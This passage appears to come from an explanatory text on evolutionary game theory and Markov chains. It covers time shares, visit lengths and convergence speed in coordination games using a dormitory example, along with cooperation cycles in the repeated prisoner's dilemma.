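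The choice of region matters more in large populations. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, points out that at any fixed noise level, however low, every individual state has practically zero probability if there are enough players. In a dormitory of a hundred students, with a one-in-ten chance of a mistake and the border still at one third, all hundred are on system 1 in only about 0.003% of revisions, but 80 or more are on it in 99.9% of them.

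Miękisz therefore distinguishes stochastic stability, which concerns vanishing mistakes in a population of fixed size, from *ensemble stability*. A state is ensemble stable if, at a given low noise level and in a large enough population, play spends nearly all its time in that state or small perturbations of it. A stochastically stable state need not be ensemble stable. In some of Miękisz's games, where players with three strategies interact with their neighbours, a stochastically stable strategy is used with arbitrarily low frequency in the long run. Its share becomes large only when the noise is extremely low, so a forecaster with a realistic noise level should add up the time fractions across a region of similar states instead of looking for the stochastically stable state.

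In models of imitation, states can also be grouped by how many strategies are in use. Fudenberg and Imhof find that if mutations have a small probability of order ε, the fraction of time with exactly two strategies present is also of order ε, and the fraction with three or more becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. An observer should therefore expect to find one strategy in use most of the time, sometimes two, and hardly ever three or more.

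### Average payoffs

If u(x) is the payoff in state x, the long-run average payoff is the weighted sum

Σ π(x) u(x).

For the dormitory, let each student be equally likely to meet any of the other nine. With z users of system 1, the average student then earns

u(z) = [2z(z − 1) + (10 − z)(9 − z)] / 90

per meeting. This is 2 if everyone uses system 1, 1 if nobody does, and 0.6, its lowest value, at three or four users. Weighting these payoffs by the long-run shares gives 1.63.

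The students' average payoff is 0.37 lower than it would be if all ten always used system 1. Almost all of this loss comes from individual students using system 2 while the custom is to use system 1. With nine users of system 1, the most common number, the average payoff is only 1.6. Spells when the custom is to use system 2 take up too little time to add much to the loss.

A modeller can also define regions by payoff. The average student earns at least 1 in 98.6% of revisions. This region contains the counts from seven to ten and the count of zero, where everyone is on system 2. Someone who observed only earnings could not tell a dormitory where everyone uses system 2 from one where system 1 is the custom but three students use system 2.

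The payoff of the average state can be a misleading substitute for the average payoff. If a society spends half its time with everyone driving on the left and half with everyone driving on the right, its average state is an even split. Drivers would often collide in that state, but the society is almost never in it.

### Crossings and the length of a visit

The dormitory could spend 0.135% of its time in system 2 through frequent short visits or rare long ones. To find out which, we count how often it crosses the border.

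A history cannot enter a region twice without leaving it in between, so entries and exits have the same long-run frequency. Call this frequency c. For a region A it equals

c = Σ π(x) P(x, y), summing over states x in A and y outside A.

Over a long history of T periods, there are about cT visits to A, and the chain spends about π(A)T periods there. The mean length of a visit is the second number divided by the first:

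mean length of a visit to A = π(A) / c.

In the one-at-a-time dormitory, the border can be crossed upward only by moving from three users to four, which has probability 0.07. The state with three users has a long-run share of 0.0079%. Multiplying the two gives a c of 0.0000055, or one crossing in each direction per 182,000 revisions. The downward move, from four users to three, has probability 0.04, and the state with four users has a share of 0.0138%, which gives the same c, as it must.

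On average, a visit to the system 2 region therefore lasts 0.00135/0.0000055, or about 246, revisions, and a visit to the system 1 region lasts about 181,000. If every student reconsiders once a week, that is about half a year and 350 years.

These averages include some very short visits. Every visit to the system 2 region starts with three system 1 users, and about a third end before that number reaches zero. A dormitory that starts with no system 1 users takes 337 revisions on average to leave that region, which is longer than the average visit. The longer figure is the better estimate of how long an established custom will last.

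The mean visit length is correct even though the regions do not form a Markov chain, but the distribution of visit lengths differs from that of a two-state chain. A two-state chain with the same shares and crossing rate would leave system 2 with probability 0.41% in every revision, so 0.41% of its visits to system 2 would last a single revision, compared with 7% in the dormitory.

A population that always moves from custom A to B, from B to C and from C back to A visits all three equally often, so the long-run share of time it spends in each custom is proportional to the mean length of a visit there. If visits last on average 10 years in A, 30 in B and 60 in C, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

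### Three forecasts that use different numbers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob discuss a pure coordination game in which students choose between two equally good systems and care only about using the same one. By symmetry, the long-run share of each system is one half. But the best short-run forecast is that the students will do what they did last period.

Suppose a dormitory has eleven students (an odd number avoids ties), who all reconsider at once and each slip with probability 0.1. Each system is the best reply when at least six students use it, so the dormitory switches only if six or more slip in the same period. The chance of this is 0.0296%, so the dormitory keeps the same system for about 3,400 periods on average.

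A forecaster could be asked three things about this dormitory.

- *What share of a very long history will it spend on system 1?* One half. This is a prediction about a single history, and in the limit there is no uncertainty left in it.
- *Will it be on system 1 at some unknown date in the distant future?* The probability is 50%. The forecaster learns very little from looking on that date, because either answer is compatible with the forecast.
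- *It is on system 1 now. Will it be there next period?* Yes, with probability 99.97%. The number comes from the transition matrix, and π plays no part in it.

The first two answers correspond to the ex post and ex ante views in Sandholm's lecture notes. People probably confuse them because they are the same number. An observer can check the first by watching one dormitory for long enough, but checking the second takes many separate dormitories, or many dates far enough apart to be nearly independent.

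The third answer turns gradually into the second as the date moves further away. Let s be the probability that the dormitory is on its present system after t periods, and let p be the chance of a switch. One period later the probability is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, and its distance from one half is 1 − 2p times what it was. After t periods, therefore,

s = ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.

| Periods ahead | Chance of being on today's system |
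|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% |
| 100 | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 77.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.1% |

Someone who watches the dormitory for a hundred periods and expects to see each system about half the time will almost certainly be disappointed. With probability 97%, the dormitory does not switch even once, so the observed share of system 1 is either all or nothing. (A slip by one or two students changes the count but not the region.)

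When one custom dominates, "same as last period" is also a better rule for predicting the next step than "always forecast system 1". It is wrong only when the dormitory switches systems, which in the one-at-a-time dormitory happens twice per 182,000 revisions, or about once in 91,000. "Always forecast system 1" is wrong whenever the dormitory is on system 2, which is about once in 740. For a date in the distant future, "always forecast system 1" is the better rule. It is still wrong 0.135% of the time, but "same as today" is wrong about 0.27% of the time, because it can fail if the dormitory is on system 2 on either date.

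Knowing the exact state improves a short-run forecast further. If a forecaster knows only that the one-at-a-time dormitory is in the system 2 region, the chance that it leaves at the next revision is 0.41%. If the forecaster also knows that the count is three, the chance is 7%, and if the count is lower, the chance is zero, because the count must reach three before the dormitory can leave the region.

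### The cycle from defection to tit-for-tat and back

A population can spend much of its time on a strategy that an equilibrium analysis would not select. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies a finite population that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat starting with cooperation. Successful strategies spread, and occasional mutations bring back strategies that have died out.

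Always defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player in a population of defectors does worse by switching to either of the other two strategies. Tit-for-tat is not strict, because always cooperate does just as well against it. In an infinitely large population without chance events, one would expect defection. Imhof and colleagues instead find that the population cycles from always defect to tit-for-tat, to always cooperate, and back to always defect. The time average of this cycle can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

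We can see how this happens with the reduced chain for rare mutations, which has one state per strategy. Take the prisoner's dilemma that Miękisz uses, where a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Let a pair play another round with probability 0.9, so that a game has ten rounds on average. The payoffs per round are then:

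| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1.4 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat loses only the first round against a defector. Now let 100 players follow the Moran process, and let all mutations be equally likely.

In a population of defectors, a single tit-for-tat player earns about 0.90, slightly less than the defectors' 1.004. But tit-for-tat players do well against each other, and once there are eight of them, they earn more than the defectors. Spreading from one player to eight takes luck. A single tit-for-tat player's strategy takes over the population with probability 4.2%, more than four times the 1% chance for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. A single unconditional cooperator earns nothing among defectors, and its strategy never takes over.

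In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector has practically no chance of taking over. Unconditional cooperators, however, earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players because everyone cooperates, so they take over by chance with probability 1%. Once they have, nobody punishes defection, and a single defector takes over with probability 41%.

The population therefore goes round the cycle, and each stage lasts until a mutant of the right kind takes over. On average, this takes about 24 tit-for-tat mutants when everyone defects, 100 unconditional cooperators when everyone plays tit-for-tat, and two or three defectors when everyone cooperates unconditionally. By the rule for cycles, the shares are roughly in the ratio 24 to 100 to 2.5. The tree formula also counts the occasional step back from unconditional cooperation to tit-for-tat, and gives 18.6% for always defect, 79.5% for tit-for-tat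 and 1.9% for always cooperate.

The population spends most of its time playing tit-for-tat because it is slow to leave it. The mutants that can replace tit-for-tat have no advantage over it, so they need about a hundred attempts to succeed. Tit-for-tat can therefore be played most of the time without being an equilibrium that resists every mutant.

How far this goes depends on the length of the game and the size of the population:

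| Players | Average number of rounds | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 10 | 18.6% | 79.5% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.4% | 88.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 57% | 43% | 0.1% |

In a three-round game, tit-for-tat loses a third of its payoff against defectors because it loses the first round. In a population of 100, 36 players must use tit-for-tat before it earns more than defection does, and it almost never spreads that far from a single mutant. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, accordingly say that the result holds if the chance of another round is large enough.

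A larger population has two opposite effects on tit-for-tat. It helps by making chance takeovers by unconditional cooperators rarer, but it also means tit-for-tat needs more users before it is advantageous. With ten rounds and 1,000 players it needs 61, and a single mutant's strategy is so unlikely to spread that far by chance that the population spends more than half its time defecting. This obstacle disappears if the game is long enough. With a million rounds on average, a population of 10,000 uses tit-for-tat about 99% of the time, although always defect is still the only strict equilibrium.

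The second stage of the cycle is faster if players occasionally defect by accident, as in the model of Baek and colleagues. Two tit-for-tat players can then keep retaliating against each other for a long time. Unconditional cooperators avoid this, so they have an advantage over tit-for-tat and invade it easily. In their example with 100 players, a tit-for-tat mutant takes over a population of defectors with probability 1.3%, only slightly above the 1% for a neutral mutant. They also include a strategy that reverses the other player's last move and, like always defect, can replace unconditional cooperators.

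An observer who sees only moves cannot tell a population of tit-for-tat players from a population of unconditional cooperators as long as nobody errs. The region "everyone cooperates" contains both, and its occupation fraction is 81.4% in the ten-round example with 100 players. The average payoff per round is therefore 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 1, or about 2.63.

The 81.4% should be compared with the neutral share, which is the share the cooperative region would have if payoffs made no difference. Mutation and chance alone would give each strategy a third of the time, and two of the three strategies cooperate with themselves, so the neutral share is 66.7%. García and Traulsen call this set of strategies biased for that reason. They use a set of eight, containing every fixed rule that specifies a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Two of the eight, tit-for-tat and always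 cooperate, cooperate in every round with a copy of themselves, and two others defect in every round. The neutral share of the fully cooperative region is therefore 25%.

With these eight strategies and equally likely mutations, García and Traulsen still find tit-for-tat by far the most common over a wide range of conditions. Always defect overtakes it only if selection is very strong, meaning that small differences in payoff have large effects on which strategies spread. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes, as a general principle, choosing strategies without such bias. A modeller can raise the forecast share of cooperation by adding more cooperative strategies to the list, without changing the game.

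## How long the long run is

A dormitory that starts on system 2 will spend 0.071% of an endless history there, but more than half of its first hundred periods. The shares of time in a finite history can differ from π for two reasons. The starting state raises the expected share of time spent in the starting region, and chance makes the actual share vary around the expected one.

### The effect of the start

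Let s(t) be the probability that the dormitory is on system 2 in period t. It is there in the next period if it stays (probability 1 − p′) or if it crosses over from system 1 (probability p), so

s(t + 1) = s(t)(1 − p′) + (1 − s(t))p.

Subtracting π₂ from both sides gives s(t + 1) − π₂ = λ(s(t) − π₂), with λ = 1 − p − p′, which is 0.9872 here. The gap between the current probability and the long-run one therefore shrinks by 1.28% per period. A dormitory that starts on system 2 has s(0) = 1, so its gap in period t is π₁λ^t. Averaging over periods 0 to T − 1 gives the expected share of time on system 2:

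π₂ + π₁(1 − λ^T) / (T(1 − λ)).

| Periods | Expected share on system 2, starting on system 2 | Starting on system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.6% | 0.031% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.066% |
| 10,000 | 0.85% | 0.071% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.079% | 0.071% |

Once λ^T is close to zero, the second term is about 78/T, so starting on system 2 adds about 78 periods there to the expected total, however long the history. The long-run share of time on system 2 is only 0.071%, and it takes about 1.1 million periods before the extra 78 raise that share by less than a tenth of its value.

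The effect of the start shrinks like 1/T in every irreducible finite chain. Pick a reference state r, and let h(i) be the average number of periods the chain takes to reach r from state i. A run from i behaves like a run from r once it gets there. It can gain time in a region A before it reaches r, and it can lose at most the same number of periods at the end, because it started its copy of the run from r late. Over T periods, the expected time in A therefore differs between the two runs by at most h(i). Since π(A) is the expected share for a run whose start is drawn from π,

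|expected share of A from i − π(A)| ≤ (h(i) + Σ π(j)h(j)) / T.

The bound also holds for periodic chains. In the two-region dormitory, with system 1 as the reference, the bound for a start on system 2 is 78.2/T, almost exactly the true effect.

Someone who simulates the chain can remove most of this effect by discarding the first part of the run, often called the burn-in. The probability that a dormitory starting on system 2 stays there for 1,000 periods without a break is about three in a million, so dropping the first 1,000 periods is plenty. An observer who wants to predict how a real society will spend its next century can't discard the early periods, because the time before the society first leaves its present custom is part of what they are predicting.

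### How much a finite history varies

A simulation's averages can still be inaccurate after the burn-in is discarded. *Singular-value gap of nonreversible Markov processes* (2026) separates the length of the burn-in from the time the simulation must then run to give accurate averages, and in the dormitory the averages take far longer than the burn-in.

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws has an error that is roughly normally distributed and shrinks like one over the square root of their number. The cycles between visits to a state are independent, so occupation fractions inherit the result. As *The Law of Large numbers for Markov chains* proves, √T times the error in the share of state x approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

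π(x)³ × (variance of the return time to x),

provided that this variance is finite, as it always is in an irreducible finite chain.

For two states, the return time to system 2 is one period with probability 1 − p′. Otherwise, it is one period plus the wait for the dormitory to come back from system 1, which averages 1/p. The variance works out as p′(1 + λ)/p². Multiplying by π₂³ shows that the share of time on system 2 over T periods has a variance of about

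π₁π₂(1 + λ) / ((1 − λ)T).

If every period were an independent draw, the variance would be π₁π₂/T. The dormitory's inertia multiplies this by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is about 155 here. A period on system 2 is usually followed by another, so about 155 simulated periods give as much information about the long-run average as one independent draw.

To estimate the 0.071% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, we need about 22 million simulated periods. A run of that length contains about 200 visits to system 2. The number of visits and their average length each typically vary by about 7% between runs, and together these variations produce the 10% standard error. For the estimate to be within 10% of the true value in 95% of runs, the simulation has to last about 84 million periods.

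The normal approximation is poor in shorter runs. A dormitory that starts on system 1 has a 91% chance of never visiting system 2 in 10,000 periods. The observed share of time on system 2 is then zero, and so is any standard error estimated from the same data. A million periods contain only about nine visits, and the standard deviation of the share is still almost half its mean.

These sums matter for chains that are too large to solve exactly, where the run length has to be judged without knowing π.

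### Relaxation time

The *relaxation time* is the number of steps over which the influence of the start fades by a factor of about e (2.718). For the two-region dormitory, it is 1/(1 − λ), or about 78 periods. Here λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, meaning that one step of the chain multiplies some pattern of deviations from π by λ without otherwise changing it. Larger chains have more eigenvalues, and if they are aperiodic, the eigenvalue other than 1 that is closest to 1 in absolute value determines how fast the influence of the start eventually fades. *Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes* derives the same rate for the correlation between the present state and a distant one.

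This definition can overstate how long averages take to settle. In the dormitory whose students always slip, the eigenvalue is −1 and the influence of the starting state never fades, but after any even number of periods the time shares exactly equal their long-run values.

In *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains*, Chatterjee (2023) proposes a definition that fits averages better. Let f be any function of the state whose average under π is zero. The relaxation time τ is the largest possible ratio of the root mean square of f to that of its expected change in one step, both taken under π, so it measures how slowly f can change. In the two-region dormitory, every such f is multiplied on average by λ at each step, so τ is again 78. In the alternating chain, f changes sign every period, so its expected change is twice its own size and τ is one half.

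The two definitions can differ a lot. Suppose a walker on a ring of 100 points either stays put or steps clockwise, each with probability one half. The walker's position after t steps remains predictable from the start for a long time, because the walker drifts round the ring at a steady pace. It takes about 2,000 steps for the influence of the start to fall by a factor of e. By Chatterjee's definition, however, τ is about 32, because the steady drift carries the walker past every point equally often. Chatterjee proves that, if the start is drawn from π, the root-mean-square error of the average of f over T steps is at most

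√(4τ/T) × (standard deviation of f under π).

For some f, the error also stays above a fixed fraction (1/132) of that standard deviation if T is less than τ/3, so a history much shorter than τ cannot give reliable averages for every f. For the dormitory, the upper bound gives 44 million periods, twice the 22 million calculated from the exact variance.

These results concern the typical error. A concentration bound limits the probability of a large one. For a finite reversible chain that starts from π, the chance that the observed share of a region exceeds its long-run share by δ or more is at most

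exp(−2δ²T(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)),

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative. The same limit applies to falling short by δ. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) credits the sharp version for such chains to León and Perron in 2004. With λ = 0, it is the inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved for independent draws in 1963. If the chain starts from a fixed state x, the bound has to be divided by π(x), because a start drawn from π is in x with that probability.

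The bound works well for common regions. In the dormitory of eleven students and two equally good systems, the relaxation time is about 1,700 periods. The bound guarantees, with probability 95%, that the share of system 1 is within five percentage points of one half after 2.5 million periods, while the central limit theorem gives 1.3 million. For rare regions, the bound is much too loose. It requires 56 billion periods to guarantee that the share of 0.071% is accurate to within a tenth of its value, while the central limit theorem gives 84 million, because the bound assumes the variance of a region occupied half the time. Bernstein-type bounds use the actual variance. Chatterjee asked whether a concentration inequality could be based on the new relaxation time, and *Bernstein-type Inequalities for Markov Chains and Markov Processes* (2024) proves one that uses the same gap.

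All of these formulas need a relaxation time, and a forecaster who can't compute it may hope to estimate it from the run. According to *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (2022), estimating it to within a relative error of η from a single run of a reversible chain takes a number of steps proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

(relaxation time) / (π of the rarest state × η²).

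For the two-region dormitory and an error of 10%, this expression is about 11 million. The run has to visit the rare region about a hundred times, so a run that has never left system 1 gives no information about how long it will stay there.

### Comparing runs from different starts

A simple check is to start several runs from very different states and compare their occupation fractions. If one run of the dormitory starts with ten users of system 1 and another with none, their expected shares of system 2 after 100 periods are 0.03% and 56.6%, so 100 periods is too short to estimate the long-run share. After 10,000 periods the gap is 0.8 percentage points.

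The check depends on where the runs start. If two runs both start on system 1, there is an 83% chance that neither visits system 2 in 10,000 periods, in which case their estimates of its share agree exactly, at zero. In a model with rare mistakes, it is sensible to start one run in each closed class of the chain without mistakes, because a run can get stuck in any of them, though in a large model the modeller may not know them all.

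The check is sharper if the runs use the same random numbers. In each period, each student draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses system 1 if the number is below 0.9 when system 1 is the best reply, or below 0.1 when system 2 is. Each run on its own still simulates the dormitory faithfully. But a run that starts with more users of system 1 than another will never have fewer later, because any number that leads a student to system 1 in the lower run also does so in the higher run.

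A run from any other starting count therefore stays between the runs that start from ten users and from none. Once these two runs have the same count, they stay equal, and a run from any other start equals them too. The chance that they are still in different regions after t periods is λ^t, so they reach the same region after about 78 periods on average, which is the relaxation time. This method requires the states to have an order that play preserves. Games whose best responses form a cycle usually have no such order, so the modeller has to compare separate runs.

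### Waiting times in larger dormitories

Kandori, Mailath and Rob report the average waits for ten students and for larger populations. With forty students, they are 54,000 periods to leave system 2 and 3.1 × 10^17 to leave system 1. With a slip probability of 0.1, the binomial sums give:

| Students | Slips needed to leave system 2 | Average wait | Slips needed to leave system 1 | Average wait |
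|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 | 14 | 4.6 billion |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 | 27 | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 34 | 14 billion | 67 | 10^42 |

If the students reconsider once a week, a dormitory of ten takes a year and a half on average to leave system 2, and a dormitory of forty takes about a thousand years. Leaving system 2 requires a third of the students to slip in the same week, and in a large dormitory the share who slip is rarely far from a tenth. Once the dormitory is large, each additional student increases the average time before it leaves system 2 by about 22%, and the average time before it leaves system 1 by a factor of 2.5.

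Rarer mistakes also lengthen the waits. For ten students:

| Slip probability | Average wait to leave system 2 | Average wait to leave system 1 | Long-run share of system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 110,000 | 0.071% |
| 0.05 | 970 | 12 million | 0.008% |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 860 billion | 0.00006% |

Down the table, the long-run forecast becomes more one-sided, and the time before it applies to a dormitory that starts on system 2 grows even faster. Stochastic stability is defined in the limit as the noise goes to zero, where the forecast is most one-sided but takes infinitely long to apply.

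### Is the long run relevant?

Many economists doubt that the long-run average is a good forecast, because play can take so long to reach it. Suppose a thousand typists all use QWERTY, and a rival layout would give them twice the payoff if everyone adopted it. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the typists use the rival nearly all the time in the long run. But they only switch after 334 of them pick the rival by mistake in the same period. If each typist makes this mistake with probability 0.1, that takes around 10^89 periods on average. For any period that matters to a typist or a manufacturer, the forecast should be QWERTY, because the typists started with it.

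Ellison's (1993) *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* draws this conclusion for large populations in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and attributes their play largely to history. Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, lists slow convergence first among three major drawbacks of such models.

Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, show that small populations can be slow too. In their simulations of three players choosing between two strategies, play takes over 10^8 periods to approach the invariant distribution at a noise level of 0.01, and over 10^15 at 0.0001. They conclude that such times are too long for the distribution to have any economic meaning. The example is extreme, however, because even at the higher noise level, the mistake that ends one of the two conventions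 has a probability of one in ten million. The transition probabilities also imply that, at that level, the influence of the starting state falls by a factor of e about every million periods. This is much faster than the simulated figure suggests, though still slow for three people.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, separate four time scales. Suppose that ten of the forty students in a dormitory start on system 1, below the border of fourteen, and that students reconsider one at a time. In the *short run*, few have reconsidered and the count is still near ten. In the *medium run*, the count falls as students adopt the best reply. In the *long run*, the dormitory has settled on system 2, the equilibrium determined by its starting count. The shares match π only in the *ultralong run*, when accumulated mistakes have carried the dormitory back and forth between the systems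 often enough. Kandori, Mailath and Rob use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson would call an ultralong-run equilibrium.

If the average wait to leave the present region is much longer than the period of interest, the best forecast is that play will stay in that region, and π is irrelevant. If the period of interest is much longer than all the waits, π is the right forecast. Between these two cases, the forecaster needs the formula for the expected share over T periods.

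### Learning that is noisy in itself

Binmore and Samuelson also argue that the waits depend on where the noise comes from. In their model, players are "muddlers" who do not follow a best-reply rule. From time to time, a player compares their latest payoff, which includes a random personal shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the player abandons their current strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, but with a small probability μ ends up with the opposite strategy.

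If everyone uses the same strategy, copying can't introduce the other one, so a mutation has to. No further mutations are needed, because players sometimes abandon a good strategy after an unlucky shock, and this random abandonment, together with copying, can carry the population step by step across the border. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, enough players have to mutate at once to take the population across.

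Suppose the risk-dominant strategy is the best reply only when at least z opponents use it. For a small mutation rate μ, the speed of convergence is then of order μ^z in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of order μ in the muddling model. With 100 players, z = 33 and μ = 0.001, the expected waits are about 1.7 × 10^72 periods in the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model and 300,000 in the muddling model. Halving a small mutation rate multiplies the first wait by 2^33, or more than 8 billion, and doubles the second.

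The muddling model still slows down as the population grows. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) studies populations in which one player at a time revises, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the current shares. The larger the population, the more closely its path follows the average motion. If the average motion leads back to a resting point from all nearby states, the population stays near that point for a time that grows at least exponentially with its size. With two strict equilibria and rare mutations, muddlers have two such resting points. They escape from the wrong one sooner than best repliers do, but a population of a million still remains stuck there.

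### Neighbours

Ellison (1993) shows that the wait can be short in a large population if people interact only with a few neighbours. If the students are in a ring, like Fudenberg and Imhof's circle of players, system 1 is the best reply for anyone with at least one neighbour using it.

Suppose each student reconsiders once per period on average, at random moments, and slips with probability 0.1. The student just outside a cluster of system 1 users has one neighbour on system 1, and so adopts it with probability 0.9 when reconsidering. The last student inside the cluster also has a neighbour on system 1, and so drops it only by a slip, with probability 0.1. Each edge of the cluster therefore advances by about 0.8 students per period.

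New clusters keep appearing. A lone student who slips to system 1 goes back to system 2 on reconsidering, but either of the two neighbours may reconsider first and switch too, so the chance that the cluster grows before it disappears is about two thirds. By a rough calculation from these rates, clusters cover half of the ring after about four periods and 90% after about seven. These times don't depend on the length of the ring, because a ring ten times as long has ten times as many places for clusters to start.

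The speed in Ellison's model therefore doesn't depend on the size of the population. Weidenholzer adds that, by the same argument, the risk-dominant convention is hard to dislodge once it is in place, because it grows back from any sizeable cluster that survives a run of mistakes.

Contact with strangers can stop this spread. In *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) let each player reply to four others: two neighbours and two people drawn at random from the whole population. With the dormitory's payoffs, system 1 is the best reply if at least two of the four use it. A student at the edge of a small cluster now sees one neighbour on system 1 and, most likely, three people on system 2, so without slips, small clusters shrink from the edges and vanish. They prove that if the slip probability is above 0.065, the population still quickly reaches a state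 where most people use system 1. With a slip probability of 0.1, more than 85% do.

Distant links also slow the spread of conventions in other networks. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) describes work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi, who find that new conventions spread faster through locally clustered networks than through well-connected ones. A person changes conventions only when enough contacts have done so, and distant links mostly lead to people who still follow the old convention. Diseases spread faster through well-connected networks because one infected contact is enough to pass on a disease.

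### Small steps

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability ...*, finds that change is faster when it can pass through intermediate resting points. The five-five split is such a point in the dormitory where one group switches to system 1 at three users and the other at seven.

Suppose all ten students start on system 2 and slip with probability 0.01. Three simultaneous slips are enough to make the first group switch, and the average wait for them is about 8,800 periods. The five-five split can then last until two slips in the second group bring the count to seven, which takes about another 1,100 periods. The whole change takes about 10,000 periods. If all ten students had the same threshold of five, the change would need five simultaneous slips, and the average wait would be 41 million periods.

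Ellison turns this into a general test that compares two numbers. The *radius* of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can move play out of its basin of attraction. The *coradius* is the number of mistakes needed to reach the basin from the worst possible starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable. For "everyone on system 1" in the two-group dormitory, the radius is 4, because four mistakes bring the number of people on system 1 down to six, and the second group then leaves. The coradius is 3 + 2 = 5, so the test does not show that this convention is stochastically stable.

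The *modified coradius* subtracts the radius of each intermediate resting point. The five-five split has radius 2, so the modified coradius here is 3. System 1 has radius 4, which is greater than 3, so it is stochastically stable. The modified coradius also bounds the wait, which is at most of order 1/ε³ here instead of 1/ε⁵. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a convention that fails it may still be stable, and the modeller can then check by counting mistakes in trees.

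### Frequent mistakes and small samples

Even if everyone meets everyone, the wait to leave the worse convention need not grow with the population. Kreindler and Young study logit choice, where a mistake is more likely the less payoff the player loses by it, and hold the noise fixed instead of letting it vanish. They find that the wait stays bounded however many people there are if the noise is above a critical level, but grows exponentially with the population if the noise is below it.

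We can find the critical level for a large dormitory from its average motion. If a share x of the students use system 1, system 1 promises 2x and system 2 promises 1 − x, so a student who reconsiders chooses system 1 with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 1))).

The share of users tends to rise whenever f(x) is greater than x. At β = 3.11, the curve f(x) just touches the line x at a share of about 12%. When play starts from zero, the share gets stuck below that point for larger β and keeps rising for smaller β. A β of 3.11 corresponds to an *initial error rate* of 4.3%, which is the probability of choosing system 1 when nobody else uses it.

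At an initial error rate of 5%, the average motion takes the dormitory from zero users to 90% in about 15 periods, if each student reconsiders once per period on average. Kreindler and Young report waits of 20 to 50 periods for error rates of about 5%, similar to those in models with neighbours. If students instead make mistakes with a fixed probability of 0.1, the share of users rises to 10% and stops there, even though the initial error rate is twice as high. Under logit choice, each new user reduces the payoff a student loses by choosing system 1, so more students choose it. With fixed mistakes, the chance that a student chooses system 1 stays the same until a third of the students have switched.

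The required error rate depends on how much better the new convention is. If the two conventions are nearly equal, the critical β is close to 2, which means an initial error rate of about 12%. A β of 2 or less is enough for any advantage, however small, but this much noise makes the forecast less sharp. At β = 2, if the payoff from a match on system 1 is only 10% higher than from a match on system 2, the population settles with about 79% of people on system 1. Starting from zero, it takes about 16 periods for half the population to use system 1.

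Limited information can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young recount a result by Sandholm from 2001 in which players reply to small random samples. If each student looks at just two others, system 1 is the best reply unless both use system 2. With slips of probability 0.1, the share of system 1 users then changes per period by about

0.1 + 0.8(2x − x²) − x = 0.1 + 0.6x − 0.8x².

This is at least 0.1 whenever x is between zero and one half. A dormitory that starts with no users therefore takes at most about five periods on average to reach one half, while the average motion takes about three.

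The five-period bound is a simple case of the method of Ellison and colleagues. They look for a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative quantity that falls on average by at least a fixed amount c per period whenever play is outside a target set. If it starts at V, the expected time to reach the target is at most about V/c. Here the function is the distance from one half, which starts at 0.5, and c is 0.1. The method doesn't require the population to have a simple average motion, so it also works for their model with neighbours and strangers, where the state must record what each person is doing.

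Ellison and colleagues say that a model has *fast convergence* to a set only if the probability that play leaves the set within any fixed time also goes to zero as the population grows. Without this condition, a population that only passed through system 1 on its way elsewhere would count as having converged to it.

Most of these results are about games with two strategies. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, extend the study of convergence times to a much wider class that includes coordination games, potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. They measure how long a large population takes to come close to a Nash equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, this can happen long before the share of time spent near each equilibrium matches π.

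## How the choice of noise changes the prediction

The ergodic theorem gives every irreducible chain exactly one set of long-run time shares, but two chains that describe the same game can have very different shares. The dormitory's shares depend on the ratio of the chance of leaving system 1 to the chance of leaving system 2. Both events are rare, and a change in how people make mistakes can make one of them thousands of times rarer without changing the other's probability.

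Suppose students slip with probability 0.1 whenever system 1 is the best reply, as before, but only with probability 0.01 whenever system 2 is, perhaps because system 1 is harder to set up. The chance of leaving system 1 is still 0.0000091 per period. Leaving system 2 takes four slips at once, so the chance of leaving it falls from 0.0128 to 0.0000020. The dormitory now spends 82% of its time on system 2 instead of 0.071%.

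### Mistake rates that differ between states

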